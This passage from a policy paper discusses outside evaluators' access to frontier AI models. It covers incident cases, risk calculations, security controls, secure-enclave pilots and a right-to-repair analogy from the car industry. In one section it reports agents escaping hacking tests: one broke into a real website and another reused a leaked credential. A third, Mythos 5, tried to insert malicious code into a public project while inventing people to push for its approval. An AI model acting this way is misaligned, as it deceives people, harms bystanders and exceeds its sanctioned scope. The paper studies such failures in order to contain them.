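The other cases in the paper are less relevant to researcher access, because refusing outside evaluators would not have prevented them. In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled OpenAI's models by querying them on a large scale, which would make DeepSeek an ordinary user breaking the rules. The problem has continued, as OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a September 2026 post about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign. In another case, US prosecutors charged a former Google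 employee with stealing trade secrets about Google's AI data centres. In a third, a criminal used Anthropic's coding tool to develop ransomware.

Two cases involved suppliers, which, like evaluators, hold other companies' secrets on their own systems. Attackers stole credentials for a Salesloft chatbot and used them to take large amounts of data from companies that had connected the chatbot to their customer records. An Anthropic contractor left a folder of fine-tuning guidance open to the public, though apparently nobody misused it. The paper classifies this second case as access persistence, although the cause was a badly configured folder, not access that had outlasted a project. Both cases support checking an evaluator's own security before giving it anything to store.

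No thief in these cases obtained a closed model's weights through an outside evaluator. This is only mildly reassuring, because disclosure of incidents remains limited, as Hurel and colleagues note, and few evaluators have had deep access for long. The 3/n rule for tests without a failure applies here too. If evaluators had spent a total of 50 years with deep access (an invented figure) and no theft had occurred, the yearly rate of theft could still be as high as 6%.

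### The evaluator incidents of August 2026

The matrix hardly covers the kind of failure that has occurred most clearly at outside evaluators recently. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had strayed onto the real internet during two outside organisations' tests of hacking ability. Both tests used models with weaker safeguards than the public versions so that the evaluators could measure the models' capabilities.

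One of the evaluators was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had asked models to break into a simulated network. It let them use the internet to download tools, as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent (a model working by itself over many steps) went beyond the exercise in 10 of 122 runs, taking 19 unsanctioned actions in all. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

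In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem and found no evidence that harm had resulted.

The other evaluator was Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills for several developers. It meant to isolate its test from the internet but misconfigured it. Its staff had also invented a company for the models to attack, without realising that the name matched a real web address. An OpenAI model mistook the real site for part of the exercise and broke into it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports such incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. They were hard to spot because they usually happened after hundreds of steps, amid logs already full of simulated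 attacks.

The two rates are not directly comparable. AISI deliberately gave its agents open internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. One agent also left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so some of the runs were not independent.

Irregular mentions that developers usually expect results from at least thousands of simulations in about 48 to 72 hours. It does not blame the deadline for the error, but a developer that allows three days for a complex test leaves little time to check whether the test is really sealed, and so adds to the risk it is worried about.

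Hurel and colleagues distinguished deliberate attacks by people, accidents, and misbehaviour by the model, and focused on the first two. Irregular's faulty setup would count as an accident. But the matrix has no column for a model that harms a bystander while trying to pass a test, and its row for tools and connections has no rating for weaponisation. A developer that relied on the matrix alone in July would have worried about what evaluators might take from the model and overlooked the harm it might do during testing.

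The same thing can happen with no outsider present. The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, began in one of OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI (2026) announced it two weeks before the August disclosure, and Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have gained internet access. If a developer would otherwise run a dangerous test itself, handing it to an evaluator changes the risk only by the difference in how well the two contain the test, and may reduce it. If the test would not happen without the evaluator, access adds all of the test's risk, but also everything the test reveals.

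In August, OpenAI promised a review but did not describe any finished changes. It said it would reconsider how it identifies riskier tests, agrees their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It also planned to set expectations for isolation, credential handling, monitoring and when to stop a test, and to clarify who must tell whom when something goes wrong. The evaluators' changes were more definite. AISI began building tighter network controls and live monitoring, and Irregular disabled the faulty test and expanded its manual checks.

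*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's September principles for outside assessment, which call for authorised testing under realistic conditions, including how agents interact with sandboxes and access controls. Those realistic conditions make the tests both valuable and hazardous. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and described a secure environment for them on OpenAI's premises.

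### A calculation with invented numbers

The following example illustrates marginal risk with invented figures, because nobody has published real ones. Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees, each with a 0.01% chance per year of being compromised, meaning that an attacker gains control of their access or they misuse it themselves. If these events are independent, the chance that nobody is compromised in a year is (1 − 0.0001)^1000, or about 0.905, so the chance of at least one compromise is about 9.5%.

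Now the developer gives access to six outside assessors. Because it trusts their security less, it assumes that each is ten times as likely as an employee to be compromised, at 0.1% per year. The chance that none of the six is compromised is (1 − 0.001)^6, or about 0.994. Multiplying this by the chance that no employee is compromised gives about 0.899, so the total risk rises by about half a percentage point, to about 10.1%.

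This estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, so it does not prove that access adds almost no risk. The next table changes the assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Yearly risk without assessors | Yearly risk with assessors | Added, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting example | 9.52% | 10.06% | 0.54 |
| Assessors are 100 times as risky as employees | 9.52% | 14.81% | 5.30 |
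| Only 50 employees have access as deep as the assessors' | 0.50% | 1.09% | 0.60 |
| Assessors have access for six weeks, and it ends on time | 9.52% | 9.58% | 0.06 |
| One shared weakness would compromise every employee at once | 0.01% | 0.61% | 0.60 |

The assumption of equal access is the least realistic. Most of a developer's staff cannot copy the weights, so a compromised engineer is a much greater loss than a compromised recruiter. If only 50 employees have access as deep as the assessors', the assessors more than double the risk of a compromise at that depth, but the absolute increase is 0.60 percentage points, only slightly more than in the starting example.

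A developer can therefore say that assessors would double its risk, and an evaluator can say that they would add 0.60 percentage points, and both would be right. The increase in percentage points is the better guide, because multiplying it by the size of the possible loss gives the expected loss that access adds. An increase of 0.60 points could be too much if the model's weights might be stolen, but it might hardly matter if the worst outcome were a leaked test report.

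The developer could settle part of this disagreement, without revealing any secrets, by stating how many of its own people already have this access. If several hundred do, the developer would need a special reason to claim that six more would be intolerable, but its caution is easier to understand if only five do.

### Time, location and choice of target

The starting example gives the assessors access for a full year. Real projects can be much shorter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot on OpenAI's premises. If risk is proportional to time, six weeks of access for six people adds only about 0.06 percentage points. This holds only if their access ends after six weeks and they keep nothing sensitive. An account left open keeps adding risk, which is why access persistence matters so much in RUSI's findings.

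Where the assessors work affects the multiplier. Ten times an employee's risk might be reasonable for assessors who connect from another organisation's laptops, but it may be too high for those who work in the developer's building, on its equipment and under its monitoring. None of the incidents so far gives a reliable multiplier for either group.

The calculation also treats compromises as independent, but people in one company share login systems, software and managers, so one weakness can expose many of them together. In the extreme case, where all 1,000 employees are compromised together or not at all, the yearly chance of a compromise is only 0.01%, though the damage would be far greater. Six assessors with separate weaknesses would then account for nearly all of the total chance of a compromise. If the assessors used the same systems as the employees, they would mostly share the existing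 weakness and add less to that chance.

Attackers also choose their targets. Hurel and colleagues name state-sponsored groups as likely attackers in every category except accidental exposure, and such a group would look for the easiest way in. If six assessors are easier to attack than anyone on the staff, attackers may concentrate on them, and an average would then understate the risk from each assessor. But an assessor who is no easier to attack than the most vulnerable employee gives a determined thief little new opportunity.

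### When one evaluator serves several developers

Each developer will normally make this calculation only for itself, so it may miss a risk that arises when several developers use the same evaluator. Suppose three developers each hire a different evaluator, and each evaluator has a 1% yearly chance of a breach that exposes everything it holds. If the breaches are independent, the chance that all three developers are exposed in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If they all hire the same evaluator, that chance is 1%, ten thousand times as high, even though each developer's own risk is still 1%.

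Sharing an evaluator lowers the chance that any developer suffers a loss, from about 3% to 1%, but a single breach could then affect all three. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether three simultaneous losses are worse than three separate ones. They may not be worse for commercial secrets, but they probably are for dangerous models, since a thief who takes three at once could combine them, and governments and companies would have to respond to all three losses at the same time.

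The Irregular case shows how one fault can spread in this way, although nobody stole anything from a developer. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Irregular traced the main problem to a single test scenario it had used for several customers. It said it had no evidence that any customer's systems had been breached or that any customer's data had leaked.

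OpenAI reported that, in a test at AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another developer's agent had left in public view. A developer that examined only its own model's behaviour would not have foreseen this, because someone else's model in the same test exposed the credential.

A shared evaluator is a more valuable target, so its chance of a breach may be higher than that of three smaller ones. It can also afford better security than they can, and when one customer notices a fault, the evaluator can correct it for all of them. A developer can hire two evaluators to avoid depending on one, but if each has a 1% chance of a breach, the developer's risk rises to almost 2%.

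## Securing the access that is granted

Suppose the team checking the deception claim has asked for grey-box access. Six people will use log-probabilities and the activations of one layer for six weeks, and the developer accepts the added risk as long as it can be controlled. Controlling it is mostly ordinary computer security, but some standard measures, such as recording everything a visitor does, can ruin the test.

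### From application to first login

The application should state which model version the team will test, which layer it will read, how many queries it will send, what data will leave the developer's systems and when the work ends. A request for "activations" that specifies no layer or volume is too vague to enforce. Hurel and colleagues want developers to build environments that make it technically difficult to extract more than the evaluation needs.

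A daily limit on exported data gives the model's weights a lot of protection. In an invented example, the weights fill 744 gigabytes and the environment releases at most 100 megabytes a day, so a thief would need about 20 years to copy them out. The limit also slows the research team's exports. If one layer produces 12 kilobytes of activations per token, 3,000 transcripts of 500 tokens each produce 18 gigabytes, which would take six months to export. But if the team trains its probe inside the environment, it needs to export only the probe's scores, which total well under a megabyte. The limit doesn't protect small secrets, such as a description of the training method.

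Next, the developer checks the evaluator's security. How strict the check should be depends on what the evaluator will store. A team that works on the developer's machines and keeps only the scores has little worth stealing except its logins, so a small nonprofit working this way should not need the same defences as a company that holds model weights.

Each of the six people then gets a personal account, protected by a hardware key and limited to the agreed layer. Charnock and colleagues also suggest vetting, session limits and activity logs. The logs can show when evaluators go beyond the agreed review or when someone misuses a valid login.

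Before access begins, the developer and the evaluators should agree who must report an incident to whom, and how fast. Hurel and colleagues would require evaluators to report dual-use abilities (those with both harmful and harmless uses) within a set number of hours, but do not propose a number. Developers should have a similar duty to evaluators, because a breach of the evaluators' workspace could expose their unpublished tests.

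### Who is responsible for each control

Hurel and colleagues list controls for each risk and assign responsibility for them. The developer is solely responsible for every technical control and for the procedural controls against reconstruction. The two sides share responsibility for the rest.

| Risk | Technical controls | Procedural controls | Contractual controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Watermarked outputs; secure enclaves; environments that block exports | Access only for the evaluation; session logs; staff screening; rules for storing transcripts | Protection of intellectual property; destruction of data |
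| Reconstruction | Separate compartments; an interface limited to the task; statistical noise that hides individual data | Need-to-know approval; review of query patterns | No competing use; no collecting of outputs for distillation |
| Jailbreak | Isolated fine-tuning; limited access to safety-training components | Coordinated disclosure; a time limit on attack testing | Responsible disclosure |
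| Weaponisation | Tiers of access by clearance or scope | Vetting; coordinated disclosure of dangerous abilities | Prompt notice of dual-use abilities; safe harbour for good-faith research |
| Accidental exposure | Secure enclaves; tools that detect leaking data | Training; a plan for unexpected discoveries | Incident notice; joint security standards |
| Stolen credentials | Multifactor login; hardware keys; least privilege | Training; monitoring for unusual activity | Breach notice; a check of the evaluator's security before access |
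| Persistence | Automatic expiry of credentials | Regular access checks; offboarding checklists | End dates; termination procedures; a search for dormant accounts |

The table has no row for model manipulation, although Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access. Isolated fine-tuning, listed under jailbreaks, would address part of this risk. An agreement that allows fine-tuning should also require the developer to keep the altered copy separate from the version it releases and to delete that copy afterwards.

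When both sides share a task, such as looking for dormant accounts, each may assume that the other has done it. The agreement should therefore name one person for each shared task. The evaluator should also find out early who will review its query patterns, because that person will see much of the test.

### Four places to run the test

The developer's choice of environment affects both what the team can do and what a thief could take.

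| Environment | What the evaluator can do | What the developer still exposes | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted programming interface | Send queries and receive selected internals | Logins, and anything an attacker can infer from the returned numbers | Engineers' time to build and maintain it | Someone steals a login, or the developer watches the test |
| Secure enclave | Run computations that both sides approve, with prompts the developer can't read | Weights, if the system has a flaw; sometimes the model's design | Slower computing and joint code review | A flaw leaks secrets, or approvals take too long |
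| Developer's computer on site | Use internal tools and question staff | Whatever visitors see, hear and remember | Vetting, travel and supervision | A visitor exceeds the scope, or the developer controls the visitor's notes |
| Evaluator's copy of the weights | Run any test in private | The whole model, permanently | Powerful hardware, and security to match the developer's | One leak releases the model |

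A restricted interface is the simplest choice for the grey-box team, and it has a precedent. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes how OpenAI gave Apollo Research rate-limited access to the hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini. But the interface runs on the developer's machines, so the developer can read every query. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that evaluators have only the developer's assurance that it isn't recording them, and little bargaining power to ask for stronger guarantees.

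On-site work suits claims about documents and decisions, which researchers cannot verify through an interface. Brundage and colleagues compare this arrangement to the "clean rooms" that companies use before a merger, where selected people study confidential records but take no part in decisions that those records could improperly influence.

A copy of the weights gives the evaluator the most freedom and privacy, but developers rarely allow it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's weights to keep its test questions secret. For the grey-box team, which needs only one layer of activations, a copy would add a large risk for little benefit.

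### How an enclave runs a private test on a private model

A secure enclave encrypts its own memory, so that even the company that owns the computer can't read what is inside. Both sides can put their secrets into it if they can first confirm what its software will do with them. This confirmation is called attestation. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of a program that change if anyone alters the program. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure along these lines:

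1. The two sides agree on a test, and one of them rents the machine. That side can switch the machine off but gets no other privilege.
2. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before running it. The chip signs the hashes with a key derived from secrets that its manufacturer burned into it.
3. Each side requests this signed report and supplies a random number that must appear in it, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. Each side then checks the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects.
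4. The developer sends in the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator sends in its prompts and scoring code. Both use an encrypted connection that leads only to the machine in the report.
5. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. Either may black out secret passages if the software confirms that they use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
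6. The enclave runs the test, releases the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

The two sides can exchange dummy versions of the model and the test beforehand, so each can write code that works with the other's.

A matching hash shows only which program the machine is running. To check that the program is safe, somebody has to read its source code, build the program from it and get the same hash. The lowest layers of software are closed source, so both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

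Attestation also doesn't prove that the weights in the enclave are the ones the public uses, so a developer could load a better-behaved model. Recording a hash of the weights would show whether two tests used the same file, but the evaluator would need similar proof from the public service to know that it runs that file. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) lists protection against swapped models as a possible future feature.

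### What the pilots have achieved

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined ran a pilot test with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, now AISI. OpenMined makes PySyft, open-source software for such tests. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a deliberately small test in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. It ran GPT-2, a public model from 2019 with at most 1.5 billion parameters, on five rows of a public biology dataset.

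In the pilot, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Neither side put a real secret into the enclave. The evaluator could see the model's full design, and Anthropic could see the evaluation code. The pilot was therefore too limited to support Beers and Toner's conclusion that developers could no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access.

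*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August that outsiders had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights, and that Google had not seen their prompts. One evaluator, the nonprofit auditing institute AVERI, used unreleased prompts from the benchmarking group MLCommons about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in the local context. The model ran on one Nvidia H100 processor, whose 80 gigabytes of memory could hold at most about 40 billion parameters at two bytes each.

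The evaluators still had to trust Google more than the design was meant to require. Google could not remove all of its proprietary code in time, so outsiders could not inspect everything that ran, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders also could not reproduce the exact operating system build, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Irregular describes confidential computing as involving a model owner, a user and a cloud provider, but here Google was both the owner and the cloud provider. That may be acceptable for a benchmark, but a government with classified prompts would probably want someone else to run and verify the enclave.

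Both pilots were also black-box tests. They protected the evaluators' questions without letting the evaluators see any deeper into the model.

The best evidence on grey-box tests comes from the Brussels think tank Pour Demain. Alejandro Tlaie Boria has worked there on enclaves that let an evaluator capture and alter activations and compute some gradients, while software restricts what leaves the enclave. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight Nvidia H200 processors. A year earlier, *Attestable Audits* (2025) had named the lack of multi-processor support as a limit on such tests.

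The enclave slowed activation capture by 33% to 38%, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary use of a model. Capturing activations makes the main processor send each instruction to the graphics processors separately, and the enclave has to encrypt all that traffic. In one set of timings, a run took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with capture and 2.168 seconds with capture inside an enclave, so most of the delay came from the capture tool.

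The extra computing cost is small compared with the price of an evaluation. Running eight processors for six weeks costs about $32,000 at an assumed $4 an hour each, and a 38% slowdown adds about $12,000. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that even their most basic audits could cost $300,000 to $600,000.

McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service used in the trial. The trial did not involve a closed model. According to *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, the enclave hardware is ready for production, but developers and evaluators still need to build and test the layer that exposes a model's internals. None of these pilots combined a closed model with a private test of its internals.

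Enclaves in commercial use have also had serious flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in a system built on AMD and Nvidia enclaves, the same combination as in the 2024 pilot. Eight of them could have let attackers bypass the system's privacy protections. A developer therefore has good reason to want an independent audit of an enclave before loading model weights into it. Larger models create a further risk, because the timing of messages between many processors may reveal something about the model's design.

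### When the controls spoil the test

Some security controls, such as session logs and reviews of query patterns, can detect theft but also show the developer the evaluator's questions. The developer could then train its model on them, perhaps by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments to prevent the developer from observing or influencing tests.

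One compromise is to let the developer's security staff see who is connected, for how long and how much data is leaving, while the contents of the session go into an encrypted log. The developer and the evaluator could only open the log together, and would open the relevant part after an alarm. The incidents of August 2026 showed that this would be too slow for tests of AI agents that can reach the internet, so someone has to watch those tests live. That person could work for the evaluator or for a third party.

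Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could stop automatically if a model altered its own test environment, because the hashes would no longer match. Somebody would have to add a continuing check for this to work, because the chip computes the hashes as the software loads. Even that check would not catch an agent that misused a tool it was allowed to use.

Query limits can also make a result useless. By the 3/n rule, the team needs about 30,000 queries without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 tries. If the interface allows 1,000 queries a day for 20 business days, the team can send only 20,000, which is too few to support the claim even if the model never fails. Both sides could have worked this out before the project began.

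Approvals cause a similar problem because every new experiment in an enclave needs both sides' consent, and a good evaluator often changes the next experiment after seeing the last result. If each approval takes one working day, an evaluator can run at most 20 experiments in sequence in 20 working days. The developer can shorten the wait by approving a family of experiments in advance, such as any probe on the agreed layer that exports only scores.

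An evaluator can look for such damage in several ways:

- It can write down the queries, tools and response times it needs before it starts, and compare them with what it gets.
- It can run its method through the same environment on a model with a known planted fault. If the method finds the fault elsewhere but not there, the controls are probably to blame.
- It can repeat a few fixed prompts throughout the project. A sudden change in their log-probabilities suggests that somebody has changed the model or its settings.
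- It can hold back a random half of its prompts until the end. If the model does much better on the half that the developer could have seen, the questions may have leaked.

None of these checks proves bad faith. The evaluator should first report the problem to the developer and allow a short time to fix it. If the developer doesn't fix it, the published report should list what the evaluator asked for, what it received, and what the developer refused and why. The report should conclude only what the completed tests can support.

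Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they want disputes to go to independent arbitration. An adverse inference seems fair when the company gives no explanation, but it would be unfair when the company has named a real risk and offered another way to get the same evidence.

### Closing the project

On the last day of access, the accounts should expire automatically, and a named person should check that they have. On-site visitors return their devices, and any enclave shuts down. The developer deletes any fine-tuned copies of the model. An evaluator that held the weights can certify that it destroyed them, but nobody can prove that no other copy exists.

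If an evaluator deletes every transcript, it will have none to support its findings if the developer later disputes them. The developer could instead keep an encrypted archive of the transcripts that opens only with both sides' keys, while the evaluator keeps a hash of the archive. If anyone alters the archive afterwards, the hash will no longer match. The agreement should also specify how long the developer must keep the archive, because the transcripts can't be recovered from the hash.

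## How car makers' security objections to sharing data were tested

A developer may cite security as the reason for refusing access even when an evaluator offers safeguards like these. Outsiders can rarely check that reason, because the evidence behind it is usually secret too. Car manufacturers cited security for years when they withheld repair data. Regulators, courts and legislators in the United States and Europe have since examined that claim, and their work suggests what to ask when a developer refuses white-box access.

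### From a port in the car to a wireless link

A mechanic diagnoses a modern car by plugging a tool into a port inside it and reading its error codes. After some repairs, the mechanic must also reprogram the car to recognise a new part. *Vehicle Repair*, a 2024 report from the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes how independent garages won access to these functions. In 2012, Massachusetts voters approved a law that entitled car owners and independent garages to the same repair data that manufacturers gave their dealerships.

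Trade associations for manufacturers and independent garages then signed a national memorandum in 2014. Manufacturers promised garages the same information, data and tools that dealerships got, on "fair and reasonable terms". The memorandum isn't binding, but it created a process for settling disputes. Most of the manufacturers and repair businesses that GAO interviewed thought garages had generally been able to get what they needed since then.

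However, the memorandum largely left out telematics, the systems that send a vehicle's data wirelessly, usually to its manufacturer. The exception was repair data that dealerships received this way and garages could not get by other means. This gap mattered much more by model year 2023, when almost every new car sold in the United States sent some data to its manufacturer.

In November 2020, nearly three-quarters of Massachusetts voters approved the Data Access Law, although manufacturers had spent $25 million opposing it, according to the Office of Sen. Warren (2023). From model year 2022, the law requires any car sold in the state that uses telematics to have a standard, open platform through which owners and the garages they choose can directly access its mechanical data and send commands to the car. Manufacturers may not require their own authorisation for access to the car's diagnostic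 systems, but the law allows a standard authorisation system run by an unaffiliated body.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents manufacturers, sued within weeks. In July 2023, while the case was pending, industry associations renewed their 2014 promises and extended them to telematics data that garages needed for a repair and couldn't get otherwise. The promises were still voluntary, and in November 2023 Maine's voters approved a law similar to the one in Massachusetts.

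### What garages said they were losing

Of the 14 independent repair businesses and associations GAO interviewed, 11 agreed with the manufacturers that the port still supplied everything needed to repair a car, without wireless data. Six of the eight manufacturers said they gave their dealerships no access to telematics data. The other two said they gave dealerships some access and gave garages a similar level.

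The garages were more worried about losing customers. A manufacturer that sees a fault first can send the driver to a dealership before any garage knows about it, and ten of the 14 raised this concern. If manufacturers later gave dealerships the data, a dealership could also diagnose the car remotely, while a garage would have to ask the owner to bring it in. *Closing Shop* (Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly, 2026) describes a Lexus app that reports an oil problem and offers a button for contacting the dealer. A mechanic interviewed for it said that with the same data he could order the parts before calling the customer.

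Garages had other complaints about access. One told GAO that its diagnostic tool couldn't reach the tyre pressure system, so it had to take some cars to a dealership. In the survey by Wiens and colleagues, 88% of mechanics had turned away a repair in the past year because they lacked the software. *'Right to repair' is coming to cars* (Hong, 2026) cites a study which found that 51% of garages sent up to five cars a month to dealerships because of restrictions on data. It attributes the study to the Auto Care Association, a trade group for the independent repair industry.

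Both surveys come from groups campaigning for access, and "up to five" could mean one. Independent garages' revenue grew by about 43% from 2014 to 2022, while dealerships' revenue from repairs and parts grew by 45%. These figures show no general collapse of independent repair under the 2014 memorandum, but they can't rule out a later shift towards dealerships.

### The danger the manufacturers described

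In its complaint, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2020) warned that access to vehicle data and systems "could, in the wrong hands, spell disaster". This argument is strongest for write access, the ability to send commands to a car, because reading an error code will not cause a crash.

A car's telematics unit can be connected to the computers that control steering, acceleration and braking. If a garage can send commands through that unit remotely, so can a thief who steals the garage's login. The thief might then harm thousands of cars at once while people are driving them, whereas a tool plugged into a car's port can harm only that car. A platform that works the same way in every make of car would increase the danger, because an attacker could use one flaw against all of them. The car maker would also have to answer for the crashes without being able to decide who had access.

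Manufacturers had a real example of the danger in 2015, when two researchers took control of a Jeep through its cellular connection and Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. The attack showed that remote control of a car was possible and that one flaw could affect a huge number of cars, which is good evidence that remote write access is dangerous. But the flaw was in the manufacturer's own system and no independent garage was involved, so the case is poor evidence that garages create the danger.

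Car makers also argued that if the open platform was itself a safety defect, they could not obey both Massachusetts and federal law. Federal law forbids manufacturers to sell a car they know has a safety defect and requires them to recall cars that have one.

Manufacturers also had money at stake. In a report for Congress, *Access to Motor Vehicle Software and Data*, Scherer (2024) notes that they sell parts, repair manuals, diagnostic tools and software licences to garages. They objected to open access on grounds of repair quality and intellectual property as well as security. Some efforts to keep outsiders away have no obvious connection with cybersecurity. In 2024, BMW applied for a patent on a screw shaped like its logo that common tools could not undo, though it has not put the screw into production. Manufacturers' commercial motive is a good reason to have somebody else check their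 security claims, though it doesn't make those claims false.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, had already examined manufacturers' justifications for restricting repair of many products. In *Nixing the Fix*, its May 2021 report to Congress, it found "scant evidence" for them. It had no empirical evidence that independent repairers were more or less likely than authorised ones to compromise or misuse customers' data.

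This finding undermines any objection that depends on garages being less trustworthy than dealerships. It is much weaker evidence against the objection to remote commands, because attackers would target a platform that reaches thousands of moving cars even if every garage were honest and careful.

### Two letters from the safety regulator

Massachusetts did not enforce its law for more than two years after the vote, having agreed to wait while the lawsuit continued. It began enforcement on 1 June 2023. Twelve days later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, sent 22 manufacturers a letter telling them not to comply. NHTSA (2023) interpreted the law as requiring "open remote access" to telematics, including the ability to send commands. It warned that an attacker "here or abroad" could use such access to manipulate steering, acceleration,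 braking or air bags in many vehicles at once. It concluded that federal safety law preempted, or overrode, the state law.

NHTSA also objected to the simplest way of complying, which was to switch telematics off. Subaru and Kia had done this in new cars, and the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office had cited them as proof that compliance was possible in its *Attorney General's Supplemental Brief on Post-Trial Evidence* (2022). NHTSA said that cars without telematics could not call for help after a crash or receive some safety repairs wirelessly, and that its own investigators would lose data.

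The Auto Care Association replied that NHTSA had misread the law, which required secure access for owners. Each side could quote the statute, which calls for an "open access platform" that also communicates securely. NHTSA also wrote in its letter that the 2014 memorandum already gave garages secure access to telematics, but the memorandum had mostly left telematics out.

On 22 August, ten weeks after its first letter, NHTSA (2023) wrote that, after talks with the state, it understood that a manufacturer could comply with the law by letting an owner or an authorised garage connect to a car wirelessly from close by, for example over Bluetooth. It said federal law would not preempt this approach if manufacturers implemented it properly. Both governments recognised that manufacturers would need a reasonable time to develop and test the technology.

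NHTSA had changed its understanding of what the state law required, but had hardly changed its view of the danger. In both letters it objected to remote commands to many vehicles. Short-range access removed most of that danger without keeping garages out. Suppose a stolen garage login works remotely on 100,000 cars. The thief can attack them all from another country. If the login works only over Bluetooth, the thief has to come within range of each car.

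The regulator also conceded, awkwardly for the manufacturers, that its concerns did not come from a belief that any kind of repairer, whether manufacturer, dealership, garage or owner, "necessarily poses a greater cybersecurity concern than another".

Garages welcomed the new position on the law but not the technical solution, which was short-range access over Bluetooth. The Auto Care Association said this would not create the level playing field voters expected, according to Autobody News' *NHTSA, Massachusetts Find Common Ground on State's Right to Repair Law*. In their December 2023 *Letter to NHTSA Supporting Right to Repair*, members of Congress called the arrangement a double standard because manufacturers would keep their long-range access. A garage can read a car over Bluetooth only once the car is in its yard, so it can't notice a fault and call the customer first.

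The two governments had not agreed on everything. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office replied the same day in its *Notice of Transmittal of Letter to National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2023). It confirmed that Bluetooth was one way to comply and added that cellular and Wi-Fi connections were others. NHTSA had not said that a long-range connection would be safe or lawful.

### What the courts and legislatures decided

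The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a different kind of restriction in October 2023, in case C-296/22. Fiat Chrysler had put a security gateway between the diagnostic port and the car's internal network. A garage could use the port only for limited reading unless it registered with the manufacturer, paid for a subscription and connected its tool to a server the manufacturer had chosen. The repair chain ATU and the windscreen company Carglass challenged these conditions in Germany, and Fiat Chrysler defended them as protection against cyberattacks.

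The court ruled for the repairers. EU law obliges manufacturers to give independent garages access to diagnostic and repair information, and the court held that manufacturers may not add conditions beyond those in the regulation, even for write access. Otherwise each manufacturer could decide how far to comply. The court decided who may set the conditions, and did not find that gateways were useless or that write access was harmless. Lawmakers can still add stricter conditions.

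The Massachusetts case moved much more slowly. The trial took place in June 2021, but the ruling came only in February 2025, from a judge who had taken over the case a month earlier. MLex's *US automakers fail to get Massachusetts right-to-repair law blocked* (2025) quotes her as concluding that the Alliance had "not met its burden to prove" that the state law obstructed federal law. She also held that the Alliance lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case on behalf of its members. According to Law360's *Alliance for Automotive Innovation v. Andrea Joy Campbell*, she based her ruling on a narrow reading of the statute's scope and the lack of a clear conflict with federal law.

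The decision was a defeat for the manufacturers' legal argument, and only indirectly for their security argument. Seyfarth's *Judge Denies Industry Challenge To Massachusetts Data Access Law* (2025) explains that the state had argued a manufacturer could comply at once by disabling telematics, or within months by supplying a wireless adapter for the port. If any safe way to comply exists, federal and state law don't conflict, and a court doesn't need to decide whether the full open platform would be safe. That platform had not been built, so nobody could have tested it. The Alliance told WBUR (2025) that the decision would "introduce potential security risks".

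CollisionWeek's *Alliance for Automotive Innovation Appeals Federal Judge's Dismissal* (2025) reported that the Alliance filed an appeal in March 2025. Secure Repairs, which represents security professionals who favour repair access, joined a brief asking the appeals court to uphold the law, so there was security expertise on both sides.

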